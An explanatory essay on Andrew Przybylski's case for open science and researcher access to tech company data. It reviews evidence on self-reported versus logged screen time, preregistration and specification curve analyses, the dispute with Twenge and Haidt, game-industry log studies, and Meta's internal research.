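# Andrew Przybylski's case for open science and researcher access to tech company data

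## Przybylski's argument and the trouble with self-reported screen time

Andrew Przybylski is Professor of Human Behaviour and Technology at the University of Oxford, where he studies how video games, social media and other online services affect people's well-being. He trained at the University of Rochester with the motivation psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, and began by studying what makes games so engaging. According to his biography at the Oxford Internet Institute, his department, he became interested in research methods in 2011, at the start of psychology's replication crisis, when researchers repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the original results. He has advised governments and companies. In 2025 he advised a Google panel on young people and the well-being council set up by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He says he gives any industry fees to charity.

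Przybylski studies the disputed question of whether phones, games and social media damage mental health, especially that of adolescents. Some governments have already acted on the belief that they do. In November 2024, Australia passed a law banning social media accounts for under-sixteens. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), on which Przybylski is the corresponding author, contrasts such laws with a report by the US National Academies, which concluded that the published research does not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

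Przybylski's complaint is about the evidence more than the technology. Pieced together from his papers, his submissions to Parliament and his interviews, the argument goes like this:

1. Most research on digital technology and well-being relies on people's own estimates of how much they use it, and those estimates are poor.
2. Researchers have wide freedom in how they analyse the data, including the freedom to run many analyses and publish the one that gave a result.
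3. Technology companies hold much better records of what people do online, and they rarely share them with independent scientists.
4. Therefore nobody has properly tested the strong claims, whether the claim is that these products do harm or that they are safe.

Przybylski's conclusion gives technology companies no more comfort than it gives their critics, although some journalists treat him as a dependable contrarian who will play down the latest scare. In *Uncovering the impact of technology on mental health*, a University of Oxford profile, he says that technology firms do have a responsibility, and complains that they withhold the data that would show what that responsibility is. Without those data, he says, he cannot work out how dangerous TikTok is compared with a trampoline.

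Przybylski describes the situation with three comparisons. In one, companies sell pills in a world that knows nothing about vitamins or nutrition. Some customers fall ill, and the government recommends blue pills, though nobody has found out what is in them. In another, a paint company refuses to publish its ingredients. The third, more hopeful comparison is between the big platforms and the particle accelerator at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. He sees the platforms as enormous scientific instruments that could teach people about friendship, migration or conflict, but their owners use them to sell advertising.

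Przybylski's comparisons to pills and paint illustrate the problem of secrecy well, but they understate how much data he would need. Every tin of a given paint has the same contents, whereas two teenagers who open the same app see different things. An "ingredients list" for social media would therefore have to include a record of what each user saw.

Przybylski made the same complaint to a UK House of Commons committee, describing a "fundamental informational asymmetry between industry researchers and academic scientists". The committee largely agreed with him in its 2019 report, *Impact of social media and screen-use on young people's health*. It recommended that companies make anonymised, high-level data available to bona fide researchers, and that the government consider what legislation this would require. One witness pointed out that gambling operators had already shared user data voluntarily.

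Critics could reply that governments cannot wait for perfect data while children may be coming to harm. Przybylski answers that restrictions also do harm, since haphazard limits take away young people's civil rights. That is a fair point, but his argument is about which claims researchers have tested, and a government might reasonably act on an untested claim if the possible harm were bad enough.

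### Inaccurate answers and a crude total

The premise about measurement needs three terms. A self-report is a participant's own estimate, in answer to a survey, of how much or how they use a technology. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* (2026) lists the usual forms: an open estimate of time, a choice among ranges, or a rating of frequency. Log data are records of use that a device, game or online service makes automatically. Geyer, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Open-source smartphone app and tools for measuring, quantifying, and visualizing technology use*, described one such logger for Android phones, which notes the exact time at which the screen goes on, an app opens or a notification arrives. Screen time is the total time a person spends with digital devices, or with one kind of service, whatever they do there. (Apple also uses the name for the iPhone's built-in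 usage log, which supplied the log data in several of the studies below.)

Mansfield and colleagues criticize self-reported screen time because people estimate it badly and because screen time would be a crude measure even if they estimated it perfectly.

Bad estimates are to be expected because people find it hardest to recall things they do often and without much thought, and they use phones in short bursts, frequently while doing something else. The psychologist David Ellis told the UK Parliament inquiry that participants in his team's research checked their phones 85 times a day on average and had little idea they did so.

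The main evidence on the size of the error comes from a review by Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Following a plan they had published in advance, they searched for every study that had collected both self-reports and log data from the same people, and ended up with 47 records. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, covering about 52,000 participants, the pooled correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Logged use therefore accounted for only about 14% of the variation in what people reported. Questionnaires about "problematic" or addictive use had an even weaker correlation with logged use, at 0.25.

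Parry and colleagues also checked whether the reports were right on average. The group's mean estimate fell within 5% of its logged mean in only 3 of 49 comparisons (6%). Twenty-three groups overestimated and 23 underestimated, so researchers cannot correct old surveys by subtracting a fixed amount from every answer. These are group averages, in which one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. *Likes and impulsivity*, a study of smartphone use and impulsive choices, gives some idea of how accurate individuals are. In that study, 71% of participants overestimated their screen time, 17% underestimated it, and only 12% chose a range that contained the true figure.

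There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.38 correlation. The results varied a great deal from study to study, and the review could not explain why. Of the 66 comparisons, 49 concerned phones and only one concerned games, the subject Przybylski started with. Logs also have faults. Some count an app running in the background as active use, and a phone's log misses whatever its owner does on a laptop. If the logs are noisy, self-reports are probably somewhat more accurate than the correlation suggests.

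Agreement between two measures of screen time also depends on whether they ask about the same activity. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, a paper by Przybylski and his frequent co-author Amy Orben, compared ordinary survey questions with time diaries. A critical commentary noted that the two sets of questions covered different activities. When the commentary compared only weekday gaming in the Irish data, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.33, a real improvement, though still low.

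Even perfectly accurate estimates of screen time would have a validity problem, because they would not measure what the researcher wants to know about. Three hours might be an evening of messaging friends, doing homework, or watching videos alone, and a researcher who records only "three hours" for each loses the differences most likely to matter. In a 2017 open letter to *The Guardian*, a group of scientists called the whole concept of screen time "simplistic and arguably meaningless".

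Logs fix the inaccuracy of self-reported screen time, but an exact count of minutes on a phone doesn't show what the user was doing. A log broken down by app is better, but it can show forty minutes on Instagram without showing whether the user was chatting with a cousin or scrolling through diet videos. Tech companies hold most of the records that could distinguish those cases, which is why Przybylski's complaint about measurement leads directly to his complaint about access.

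### What the errors do to a result

How much inaccurate reports distort the results depends on whether the errors are related to well-being. The figures that follow illustrate this and are not findings.

Suppose that heavier use really does go with lower well-being, at a correlation of −0.20. Suppose too that the logs are accurate, that reported use correlates with logged use at 0.38, and that people's mistakes are unrelated to how happy they are. Then:

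observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between reported and logged use

which gives −0.20 × 0.38 = −0.076, or about −0.08. More than half of the relationship has vanished. It also becomes far harder to detect: by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), a study would need roughly 190 people to pick up a correlation of −0.20 and roughly 1,350 to pick up −0.076.

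Next, let unhappy people over-report. Take two people with identical actual use, one of whom is a standard deviation lower in well-being (the standard deviation is the usual unit of spread), and suppose that the unhappier one gives an estimate 0.15 standard deviations higher. If reported and logged use still correlate at 0.38, and ρ is the true correlation, the survey will show:

observed correlation = 0.38ρ − 0.15(1 − ρ²)

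With ρ at −0.20, this comes to −0.22, slightly stronger than the true value. With ρ at zero, it comes to −0.15. The table also includes the opposite case, in which unhappy people under-report by 0.08 standard deviations.

| True correlation | Errors in the reports | Correlation the survey shows |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | Unrelated to well-being | −0.08 |
| −0.20 | Unhappy people over-report | −0.22 |
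| −0.20 | Unhappy people under-report | 0.00 |
| 0 | Unrelated to well-being | 0.00 |
| 0 | Unhappy people over-report | −0.15 |

So a technology with no link to well-being can look worse in a survey (−0.15) than one with a real negative link (−0.08). A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

The evidence conflicts on which row describes real surveys. For *The role of depression in the discrepancy between estimated and actual smartphone use* (2021), Sewall and Parry collected usage estimates and phone logs from 325 iPhone users. Depression was more strongly associated with estimated use than with logged use, and more with overestimating than with underestimating. This pattern would make surveys exaggerate harm.

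*Objective, Subjective, and Accurate Reporting of Social Media Use* (2021), which Przybylski co-wrote with Johannes, Nguyen and colleagues, followed 96 Rochester students for five days. The students consistently overestimated their social media use, but the size of the error had no meaningful relationship with their well-being. Neither the self-reports nor the logs showed a meaningful link to well-being, so the choice of measure made no difference. The paper ends with a warning against dismissing self-report studies "blindly", a more forgiving position than the opening premise of Przybylski's argument suggests.

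The study had 96 participants, though, so it could reliably detect only moderate or large relationships. The conditions also favoured accuracy, because the students had to remember one day rather than a typical week and knew that the researchers would ask for the phone's own figures. Reported and logged use correlated at 0.57, well above the average in the review by Parry and colleagues.

There is also evidence that self-report hides relationships. *Good News! Communication Findings May be Underestimated* (Jones-Jang, Heo and colleagues, 2020) compared self-reports with logs in 294 students and 291 online workers. Correlations with well-being, social ties and problematic phone use tended to be smaller with self-reports, as the simple formula predicts. A worrying association can also remain when measurement improves. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*,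 a 2025 study of 495 American adolescents, found that both logged and self-reported social media use were associated with behaviour problems reported by parents, though neither measure can show which came first.

Johannes and colleagues put the typical correlation between social media use and well-being at about −0.10, based on data that are nearly all self-reported. Surveys alone cannot show how far this is from the true correlation. If the errors are unrelated to well-being and the 0.38 holds, the true figure would be −0.10 ÷ 0.38, or about −0.26, which is much more worrying. If unhappy people over-report their use by even a tenth of a standard deviation, the true figure could be zero.

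The same uncertainty applies to reassuring results, including Przybylski's large survey analyses, which are among the best known and also rely on self-report. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Teens and screens*, a summary of his team's work, describes the negative association the team found in three big datasets as "too small to warrant policy change". If he is right about measurement, that association is with the screen use adolescents reported, and the association with their actual use could be larger, smaller or absent.

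## Preregistration, registered reports and open data

Przybylski's second premise concerns how researchers choose to analyse data. Two researchers with the same perfect record of what adolescents do online could still make choices that are each easy to defend and reach opposite conclusions.

The Millennium Cohort Study follows British children born around the end of 2000. In *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter based on a 2019 paper she wrote with Przybylski, Orben used the study's data to relate technology use to well-being in thousands of ways. The table gives her median result under several analytic choices. A figure of −0.05 means that adolescents whose technology use was one standard deviation higher had well-being 0.05 standard deviations lower on average.

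| Choice | Median association with well-being |
|---|---|
| No control variables | −0.068 |
| Control variables included | −0.005 |
| Adolescents rate their own well-being | −0.046 |
| Carers rate it | about 0 |
| Technology means internet use at home | −0.070 |
| Technology means social media | −0.056 |
| Technology means video games | +0.013 |

Control variables are background factors, such as family income, whose influence the analysis tries to remove. A researcher who asked teenagers about their own feelings and used no controls could report that technology is linked to unhappiness, while one who asked their parents and used controls could report that it makes no difference.

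The choice of subgroup can even reverse the sign of a correlation. In *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2017) analyzed a survey of English fifteen-year-olds. Among those who used smartphones for less than about two hours on a weekday, each extra hour was associated with a score 0.80 points higher on a well-being scale running from 14 to 70. Among heavier users, each extra hour was associated with a score 0.53 points lower.

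Research on violent games has had the same problem. Many laboratory studies measure aggression with a competitive reaction-time task, in which participants can punish an opponent. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, point out that researchers have used the task in more than 125 papers and scored it in more than 155 ways.

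Researchers can get false positives without being dishonest. If there is no real effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of one dataset overlap, which lowers that figure, but researchers can easily run far more than 20. Very large surveys add a different problem, because with 100,000 respondents even a correlation of 0.007 is statistically significant.

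### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated copy of their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. Readers can then tell which findings the researchers predicted and which they found while exploring the data. Researchers can still explore, but they cannot easily present an exploratory finding as the result of a planned test. However, preregistration does not oblige them to publish a disappointing result, and a vague plan leaves most of the analysis choices open.

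The 2017 study had a preregistered plan and 120,115 participants. Przybylski and Weinstein wanted to test the "displacement" view, in which every hour on a screen replaces something better and well-being falls steadily. Their own "Goldilocks" hypothesis was that moderate use does no harm and heavy use might. They fitted a curve for each activity:

well-being = a + b × hours + c × hours²

When b is positive and c is negative, well-being rises with hours of use and then falls, peaking at −b/2c hours. For weekday smartphone use, b was 0.23 and c was −0.06, so the peak was at about 1.9 hours (1 hour 57 minutes with unrounded coefficients). The other weekday peaks were 1 hour 40 minutes for games, 3 hours 41 minutes for television and 4 hours 17 minutes for computers. Beyond the peaks, well-being fell, with an average effect size of −0.18 standard deviations, and use accounted for 1% or less of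 the variation in well-being. Eating breakfast regularly had a positive association three times as large.

The choice of controls also affected the results. Before the researchers adjusted for gender, ethnicity and local deprivation, b for weekday smartphone use was −0.50, so well-being fell from the first minute of use. If they had chosen their controls after seeing both results, readers would have had good reason to distrust the one more favorable to smartphones.

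The authors also declared three departures from the plan. Two of the intended control variables were unavailable. They dropped an analysis of total screen time because about a fifth of participants gave weekday answers that added up to more than 12 hours. They also chose to fit curves after plotting the data and seeing that a straight line would fit badly. This last change is the most serious because the curve is the main finding, but readers would not know about it without a plan to compare with the paper.

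In their time-diary study, Orben and Przybylski used separate data to develop and test their hypotheses. Orben describes in *Improving Measurement* how they first explored diaries from 4,573 Irish and 790 American adolescents. They then registered five hypotheses before researchers could obtain the British data, which covered 11,884 adolescents. The British diaries divided the day into ten-minute slots, or one-minute slots in the app version. Orben and Przybylski also set the smallest effect they considered worth discussing at a correlation of 0.10, equal to 1% of the variation in well-being.

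The British data supported the predicted negative association between well-being and total screen time in the diaries, but at −0.02 it was far below the threshold. With ordinary survey questions, the association was −0.08, and its margin of error extended just past the threshold. The bedtime results show why a separate test is useful. In the American data, using screens in the hour before bed at weekends was associated with lower well-being, at −0.13, a result that could have been published on its own. In the British data, the same association was +0.03.

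### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before anyone knows the results. If they approve it, the journal accepts the paper in principle and commits to publishing whatever the authors find, provided they follow the plan. Null results therefore get published, which preregistration alone cannot ensure, and reviewers can improve the design while it can still be changed. Reviewers can still miss weaknesses in a design they approve.

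Przybylski and Weinstein used this format for their 2019 study of violent games. They recruited 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15, and a carer for each. The adolescents named the games they had played most in the past month and estimated their hours. A coder who did not know the study's purpose looked up whether each game carried the official European badge for violence. The carers, rather than the players, rated aggressive behaviour.

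Earlier research suggested a correlation of about 0.21 between violent games and aggression. The researchers calculated that 443 participants would give them a 99% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and recruited more than twice that many. They found a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. They also reported a result they could have emphasized, which was that adolescents who agreed that they spent "a lot of time playing video games" were rated as more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.25.

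One of the planned controls deserves more scrutiny than it received in the paper. The analysis held constant adolescents' own ratings of their general aggression, which correlated at around 0.6 with the carers' ratings. If violent games make people more aggressive in general, that control removes part of the effect under study. Without any controls the correlation was 0.08, still well below the earlier estimate of 0.21. The case against that estimate therefore holds up, but the claim of no association at all depends partly on the control.

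Przybylski also co-wrote a 2025 registered report, led by Luisa Fassi, on adolescents with diagnosed mental health conditions. It used a national British survey of 3,340 people aged 11 to 19, with diagnoses made by clinical raters. Adolescents with a condition reported about 50 minutes more social media use a day than the others and were less happy with their number of online friends. Those with conditions such as anxiety or depression also compared themselves with other people more. The team had predicted these differences, so strict methods do not always produce a null result. The survey could not show whether the conditions led to heavier use or resulted from it.

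### Open data and code

Open data are research data that others can check and reuse, and open code lets them repeat the analysis step by step. Przybylski and Weinstein published the data from their 2017 study, and the teaching page *Dataset* now offers students the file with a starter script. Publishing data and code makes mistakes and debatable choices easier to find if someone checks, though it does not improve the analysis itself.

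Open data also make preregistration less convincing. Orben points out that once anyone can download a survey's data, researchers cannot prove they wrote their plan before looking at them. She and Przybylski used a different remedy for surveys that were already public.

### Specification curve analysis

A specification is one complete set of choices about measures, controls and participants. In a specification curve analysis, researchers run every defensible specification and report the whole range of results, usually as a curve from the most negative to the most positive. This stops them from publishing only one convenient analysis, although they still have to decide which specifications are defensible.

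Orben and Przybylski's 2019 paper covered 355,358 adolescents in two American surveys and the Millennium Cohort Study. In the British data they had six ways to measure technology use, any combination of 24 questions answered by adolescents or of 25 answered by carers, and the option of including controls:

6 × (2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2) × 2 = 603,979,752 specifications

They ran 20,004 of these. The median association was −0.032 in the British data, and −0.035 and −0.005 in the two American surveys. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The association was probably not due to chance. The researchers removed it from the data, drew 500 new samples and repeated the analysis on each, and none gave a median as large as the real one.

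To show how small the negative association between technology use and well-being was, Amy Orben and Przybylski compared it with the associations for other factors in the same surveys. In one American survey, eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being as technology use did, and in the British data wearing glasses had a more negative one.

### The dispute with Twenge and Haidt

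The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that social media has seriously damaged teenagers' mental health, especially girls'. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Teens and Tech*, they called the 2019 analysis "impressive and important" but objected that it did not isolate heavy social media use by girls. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues made the case formally in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), which reported correlations between social media use and well-being of −0.17 for girls and −0.07 for boys.

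Their objection to pooling is strong, because averaging one harmful activity with five harmless ones makes the harm look small. Most of the technology measures in the 2019 paper did not concern social media, and several concerned television. Twenge notes in *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* that teenagers have watched less television since 2010, so television cannot explain a rise in depression.

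Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues also disputed how small effects should be interpreted. In a commentary on *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, the published time-diary study, they reported that 12.0% of heavy screen users in the Irish data had adjustment problems on weekday figures, against 6.4% of light users. This difference is compatible with a tiny correlation. Suppose a tenth of adolescents are heavy users and everyone else has the 6.4% rate. The correlation between heavy use and problems would then be about 0.07, and heavy use would explain 0.4% of the variation. A nearly doubled risk can therefore look negligible as a share of variation, though neither figure shows whether screens caused the problems.

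In their 2020 reply, Orben and Przybylski reran the analysis with some of the requested changes, but without separating girls from boys, and the median association was still only about −0.05. They also pointed out that listening to music had an association of −0.18 with well-being in one American survey, though few people would conclude that music makes teenagers unhappy.

In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and colleagues published their own specification curves from the same three surveys. They first reproduced the original results using the original choices. Then they examined each activity and each sex separately, removed controls that might be consequences of technology use, and gave each well-being scale equal weight. For girls' social media use, the median associations ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, or roughly 1% to 6% of the variation. These were stronger than the links between girls' mental health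 and binge drinking, sexual assault or hard drug use.

Comparisons of this kind are a poor guide to harm, whichever side makes them. A drug that lowers teenagers' well-being by a full standard deviation would show a correlation of only about −0.14 if 2% of them took it, because so few would be affected. Social media use can have a stronger correlation without being more dangerous than the drug, and eating potatoes can have as strong a correlation as screen time without being a cause for concern.

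The new curves do show that the small 2019 medians depended on the researchers' choices about which analyses to include and how many of each. Carers answered one more question than adolescents, which doubles the number of possible combinations, so about two-thirds of the analyses in a full run would have used carers' ratings. Orben and Przybylski instead sampled the two about equally, which is more sensible but also a judgement. Social media had one-sixth of the weight among the British technology measures. That may be reasonable for a question about screens in general, but not for the question Twenge and Haidt were asking, for which their analysis is more relevant.

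The argument about controls is harder to resolve. Orben and Przybylski, for example, held parents' distress constant. That distress may make children unhappier and also lead them to spend more time online, in which case leaving it out exaggerates the link between technology and unhappiness. Or a child's heavy use may distress the parent, whose distress then makes the child unhappier, so controlling for it hides part of the harm. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these possibilities. The commentary on the time-diary study warned against the second mistake, while *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) used simulations to show that ignoring outside influences can bias the conclusions. Running the analysis with and without this control shows how much the result changes, but choosing between the two versions requires a theory of what causes what.

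The same dispute has since recurred. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied to critics who accused them of "blending" years, ages, countries and technologies in later work. Among other things, they denied reporting a single result for all years combined.

### Causes and weak measures

Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence about causes. *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) used this design and described the effects as "small at best" and reciprocal, with differences between the sexes. But this design still compares individuals, and Haidt argues that social media may have changed life for a whole generation, including those who stay off it. A girl who quits Instagram alone might be worse off, though all girls would gain if everyone quit. If he is right, correlations between a person's use and mood will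 miss much of the harm, even if researchers carefully preregister the analysis.

Preregistration does not make measurements more accurate. A researcher who registers a plan to correlate estimated hours with mood has committed to a calculation, but the estimates are as inaccurate as before. Przybylski and Weinstein acknowledged this in their violent games report, which relied on what adolescents and carers told them. They wrote that gaming companies mainly held the records that could improve on those answers, and that these records would be invaluable if researchers could link them to large national surveys.

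## Studies using data from game and social media companies

Game companies began supplying such records to Przybylski's team in 2020. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, studied players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville*, a cartoon shooter from Electronic Arts, and *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, a Nintendo game about life on an island.

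In this kind of study, the company emails a sample of its players and invites them to take a survey about how they have been feeling. It also turns each player's account number into a code that the researchers cannot trace back to a person. The company sends the researchers log data for the players who agree to take part, labelled with the same codes, so that the researchers can match each player's survey answers to their log data.

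A company does not need to see players' survey answers if the researchers run the survey. Nintendo's players answered on the researchers' own survey tool. Electronic Arts hosted its survey and passed the answers on, so its players had to trust the company as well as the researchers.

Very few players replied. Electronic Arts invited 250,000 adults, and 518 finished the survey (0.21%). Nintendo invited 342,825, and 6,011 responded (1.75%). Fewer than half of those respondents had any recorded play in the two weeks in question.

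People who had played more felt slightly better. For every extra ten hours of play over two weeks, well-being was 0.10 standard deviations higher among *Plants vs. Zombies* players and 0.06 higher among *Animal Crossing* players. At the *Animal Crossing* rate, an increase of half a standard deviation, one benchmark for an improvement that people can feel, would take about six more hours of play a day.

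Logged and estimated play correlated at about 0.4 in both games, close to the average in the review by Parry and colleagues. But the better data changed the conclusion less than Przybylski's argument might suggest. In *Animal Crossing*, estimated hours had about the same association with well-being (0.07) as logged hours (0.06). The logs showed something that the estimates did not only in *Plants vs. Zombies*.

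Johannes and colleagues did not conclude that games make people happier. Cheerful people may play more, and people with more money may be happier and better able to afford a console. The researchers also surveyed players during the pandemic, when players had fewer other ways to spend their time, and did not preregister their analysis.

### Following players over time

The next study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022), was much larger. Seven publishers each contributed one game, and together they invited more than five million players. Response rates ranged from about 0.05% for one racing game to 3% for *Eve Online*, a space game. The final sample of 38,935 adults answered up to three surveys, two weeks apart, and the publishers supplied six weeks of log data.

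Repeated surveys allowed the researchers to compare each player with himself or herself. Their model works out a player's usual level of play and of well-being, then looks at departures from it:

well-being now (relative to usual) = a × well-being two weeks earlier (relative to usual) + b × play in the earlier two weeks (relative to usual) + error

An extra hour of play a day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on a 13-point mood scale (95% interval from −0.09 to 0.16) and a fall of 0.04 points on a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval from −0.15 to 0.09). The average player would have to play an estimated ten more hours a day to notice any change in mood.

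The 2021 study compared how heavy and light players felt over the same fortnight. The 2022 study tested whether people who played more than usual felt different in the following fortnight. Stable differences between people, such as income or temperament, can produce the first pattern but not the second, which may be why the small positive result disappeared. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Vuorre and colleagues also found no clear sign that people who generally played more were generally happier. The wider range of games in the 2022 study and the timing may also have mattered, since the earlier surveys took place in the first year of the pandemic.

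The near-zero result is an average, so some games could still help players and others harm them. It also depends on what the model assumed about players who dropped out. Fewer than three in ten of the active players who answered the first survey answered the third. The estimated effect of play became positive if those who left were unhappier than the model assumed, and negative if they were happier. The researchers could not check which was true.

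For their next study, *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) recruited American adults themselves through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 4,184 who played on a Nintendo Switch, 1,823 gave the researchers an identifier from their Nintendo account, which the researchers sent to Nintendo to get their play history. After further dropouts and exclusions, 703 people remained, with more than 140,000 hours of play across 150 games.

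This preregistered study set a threshold for an effect large enough to matter. People notice a change of roughly 0.3 points on a five-point well-being scale, and American adults have about five hours of leisure a day, so the threshold was 0.06 points per hour of play (0.3 ÷ 5). None of the four measures of well-being had a statistically clear association with play in the previous two weeks. However, the estimates for mood and general well-being were both 0.08, above the threshold, and their margins of error were wide. More than half of the sample had not played any Nintendo-published games in those two weeks. Ballou and colleagues therefore describe the result as an absence of evidence for a link, which is a weaker claim than evidence that no link exists.

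Players' opinions of whether gaming supported or interfered with the rest of their lives did predict their well-being. That finding has the same weakness as self-reported screen time, because unhappy people may judge their gaming more harshly.

### What the companies' logs leave out

All the participants in these studies were adult volunteers, but most public worry and most proposed laws concern children. The two largest studies looked for effects over a few weeks, so they could have missed harm that builds up over years.

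The logs were incomplete too. The Switch players used 2.8 gaming platforms on average, so someone with no recorded play might have played often on a PC. Even for the Switch, Nintendo supplied records only for games that it or its close partners had published, which made up 63% of playing time.

Companies also decide how much detail to share. Electronic Arts supplied records of players' in-game scores, deaths and friendships. In a later project, Microsoft replaced the titles of Xbox games with codes, so researchers could study shooters as a genre but could not tell whether a particular shooter was harmful. Many researchers get no data because each agreement takes a separate negotiation. Przybylski told the University of Oxford that very few companies had engaged with his team in the previous three years.

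### Data donation and Open Play

Przybylski suggests bypassing the companies through data donation, in which users obtain their own records from a company and choose to give them to researchers. He says there is "no legal or technical reason" why people cannot do this at the click of a button. Currently, donors may have to request a copy of their data, wait for the file and upload it, or take screenshots of their phone's usage log. Donation stops companies from choosing the researchers, but the sample still consists of people willing to make the effort.

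The largest attempt to apply these ideas to games is a dataset that Ballou, Földes and colleagues, in *Open Play*, assembled from several sources:

| Platform | How players shared their records | What the researchers received |
|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | Gave the researchers an identifier, which Nintendo used to find the records | Title and times of each session, for Nintendo-published games only |
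| Xbox (US only) | Opted in through their Xbox account, and Microsoft sent the records | Times, genre and age rating of each session, but no title |
| Steam, an online store for PC games | Signed in to an app that the researchers had built | Time spent on each game, hour by hour |
| iPhone and Android | Uploaded screenshots of the phone's usage log | Total time spent on games each day |

Only the phone screenshots are data donation in the strict sense. The researchers collected the Steam records themselves, with the players' permission, through a connection that Steam could change or close. They still needed the companies' agreement for the two consoles.

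The team screened 34,922 people in Britain and the United States, nearly all aged 18 to 40. Of these, 2,544 shared recent records of play, and 1,978 of those also completed at least one survey during the 12-week study. The records cover 1.5 million hours and more than 10,000 games, and anyone can download them. Ballou and colleagues acknowledge that someone might be able to identify participants from such detailed records. The licence forbids users to try, and the agreements with Nintendo and Microsoft bar both companies from linking the survey answers to their customers.

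The dataset has no PlayStation records, and participants skipped 58% of the daily surveys. It also shows that logs need checking. In 21% of the player-hours in the raw Steam data, people appeared to have played for more than 60 minutes within the hour, because Steam counts time in every open game. The researchers also could not tell when a player had left a game running while away.

The team planned its main analyses as a registered report. Hassan (2024) records in *What is the relationship between video gaming and wellbeing?* that reviewers approved the plan in October 2024. The plan covers motivation, sleep and game genres. Results on motivation and sleep appeared in 2026.

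Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026), in *All BANG, little buck*, tested a prediction from self-determination theory, the theory of motivation that Przybylski's teachers Ryan and Deci developed. According to the theory, people are drawn to activities that satisfy their needs to feel free, capable and connected to others. If so, players should be more likely to play again after a session that satisfied those needs. Among 555 American players, how well a session satisfied them made almost no difference to whether they played in the next 24 hours. The researchers found much the same in separate data from 8,969 players of *PowerWash Simulator*, a cleaning game. Players who rated a session 10 out of 10 rather than 1 would be expected to play only about six minutes longer.

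Satisfaction in games did correlate with satisfaction in life as a whole. The survey answers therefore predicted each other but not behaviour, and a researcher without logs would have seen only the result that supported the theory. The team declared several departures from its plan, such as raising the upper age limit from 30 to 40 because it could not recruit enough younger players.

*Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults*, a draft by Földes (2026), covers 1,578 players. Each extra ten minutes of average daily play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. was associated with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the chance of reporting poor sleep. Late play had no meaningful association with hours of sleep, daytime sleepiness or well-being. In the daily surveys, habitual late players reported worse sleep than other people, but players did not report clearly worse sleep after playing later than usual.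 Perhaps people who sleep badly play late because they are awake anyway. The logs cannot show whether this is true, and the sleep data are self-reported.

### Facebook in 72 countries

Facebook gave Przybylski much coarser data, showing how widely people in each country used the platform. *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* (Vuorre and Przybylski, 2023) compared these data with answers that 946,798 people gave to the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, between 2008 and 2019. It found no evidence linking Facebook's spread to widespread psychological harm. According to Technology Networks, Facebook checked that its data were accurate but did not fund the study or influence its design.

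National figures don't reliably show what happens to individuals. A country could become happier overall while its heaviest teenage users became more miserable. Countries that took up Facebook were also changing in many other ways. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one outside expert warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single platform.

National figures are still useful in the dispute with Haidt, because he argues that social media has harmed a whole generation, and a survey of the whole population could detect harm that widespread. The study is evidence against a large worldwide decline in well-being due to Facebook, though it provides little evidence about teenage girls on Instagram.

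In January 2024 the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that promotes preregistration and data sharing, announced a pilot with Meta to give researchers more detailed data for studies of well-being. The studies would be registered reports, which would make it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome finding, although Meta would still decide which data to offer.

### Meta's own research

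Meta itself has also studied the question. In January 2026 Haidt, his colleague Zachary Rausch and others published a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies conducted between 2018 and 2024. Whistleblowers had leaked some of them, and others came out in lawsuits against the company. *Mountains of Evidence*, the After Babel post that introduced the catalogue, points out that Meta's researchers can see what users looked at and what they did next, while academics usually have to rely on surveys.

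The most important of the 31 is Project Mercury, an experiment from 2019 or 2020 that Meta ran with the research firm Nielsen. Meta planned to have some users deactivate Facebook and Instagram for a month. In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta then shut the research down instead of publishing it. TechSpot adds that Meta had questioned the result internally, arguing that negative press about social media had influenced the participants.

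Meta's objection is reasonable, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and say that they do. But Meta could have investigated this, for example by asking participants beforehand what they expected. Random assignment also deals with the main weakness of the surveys, which cannot separate cause from effect.

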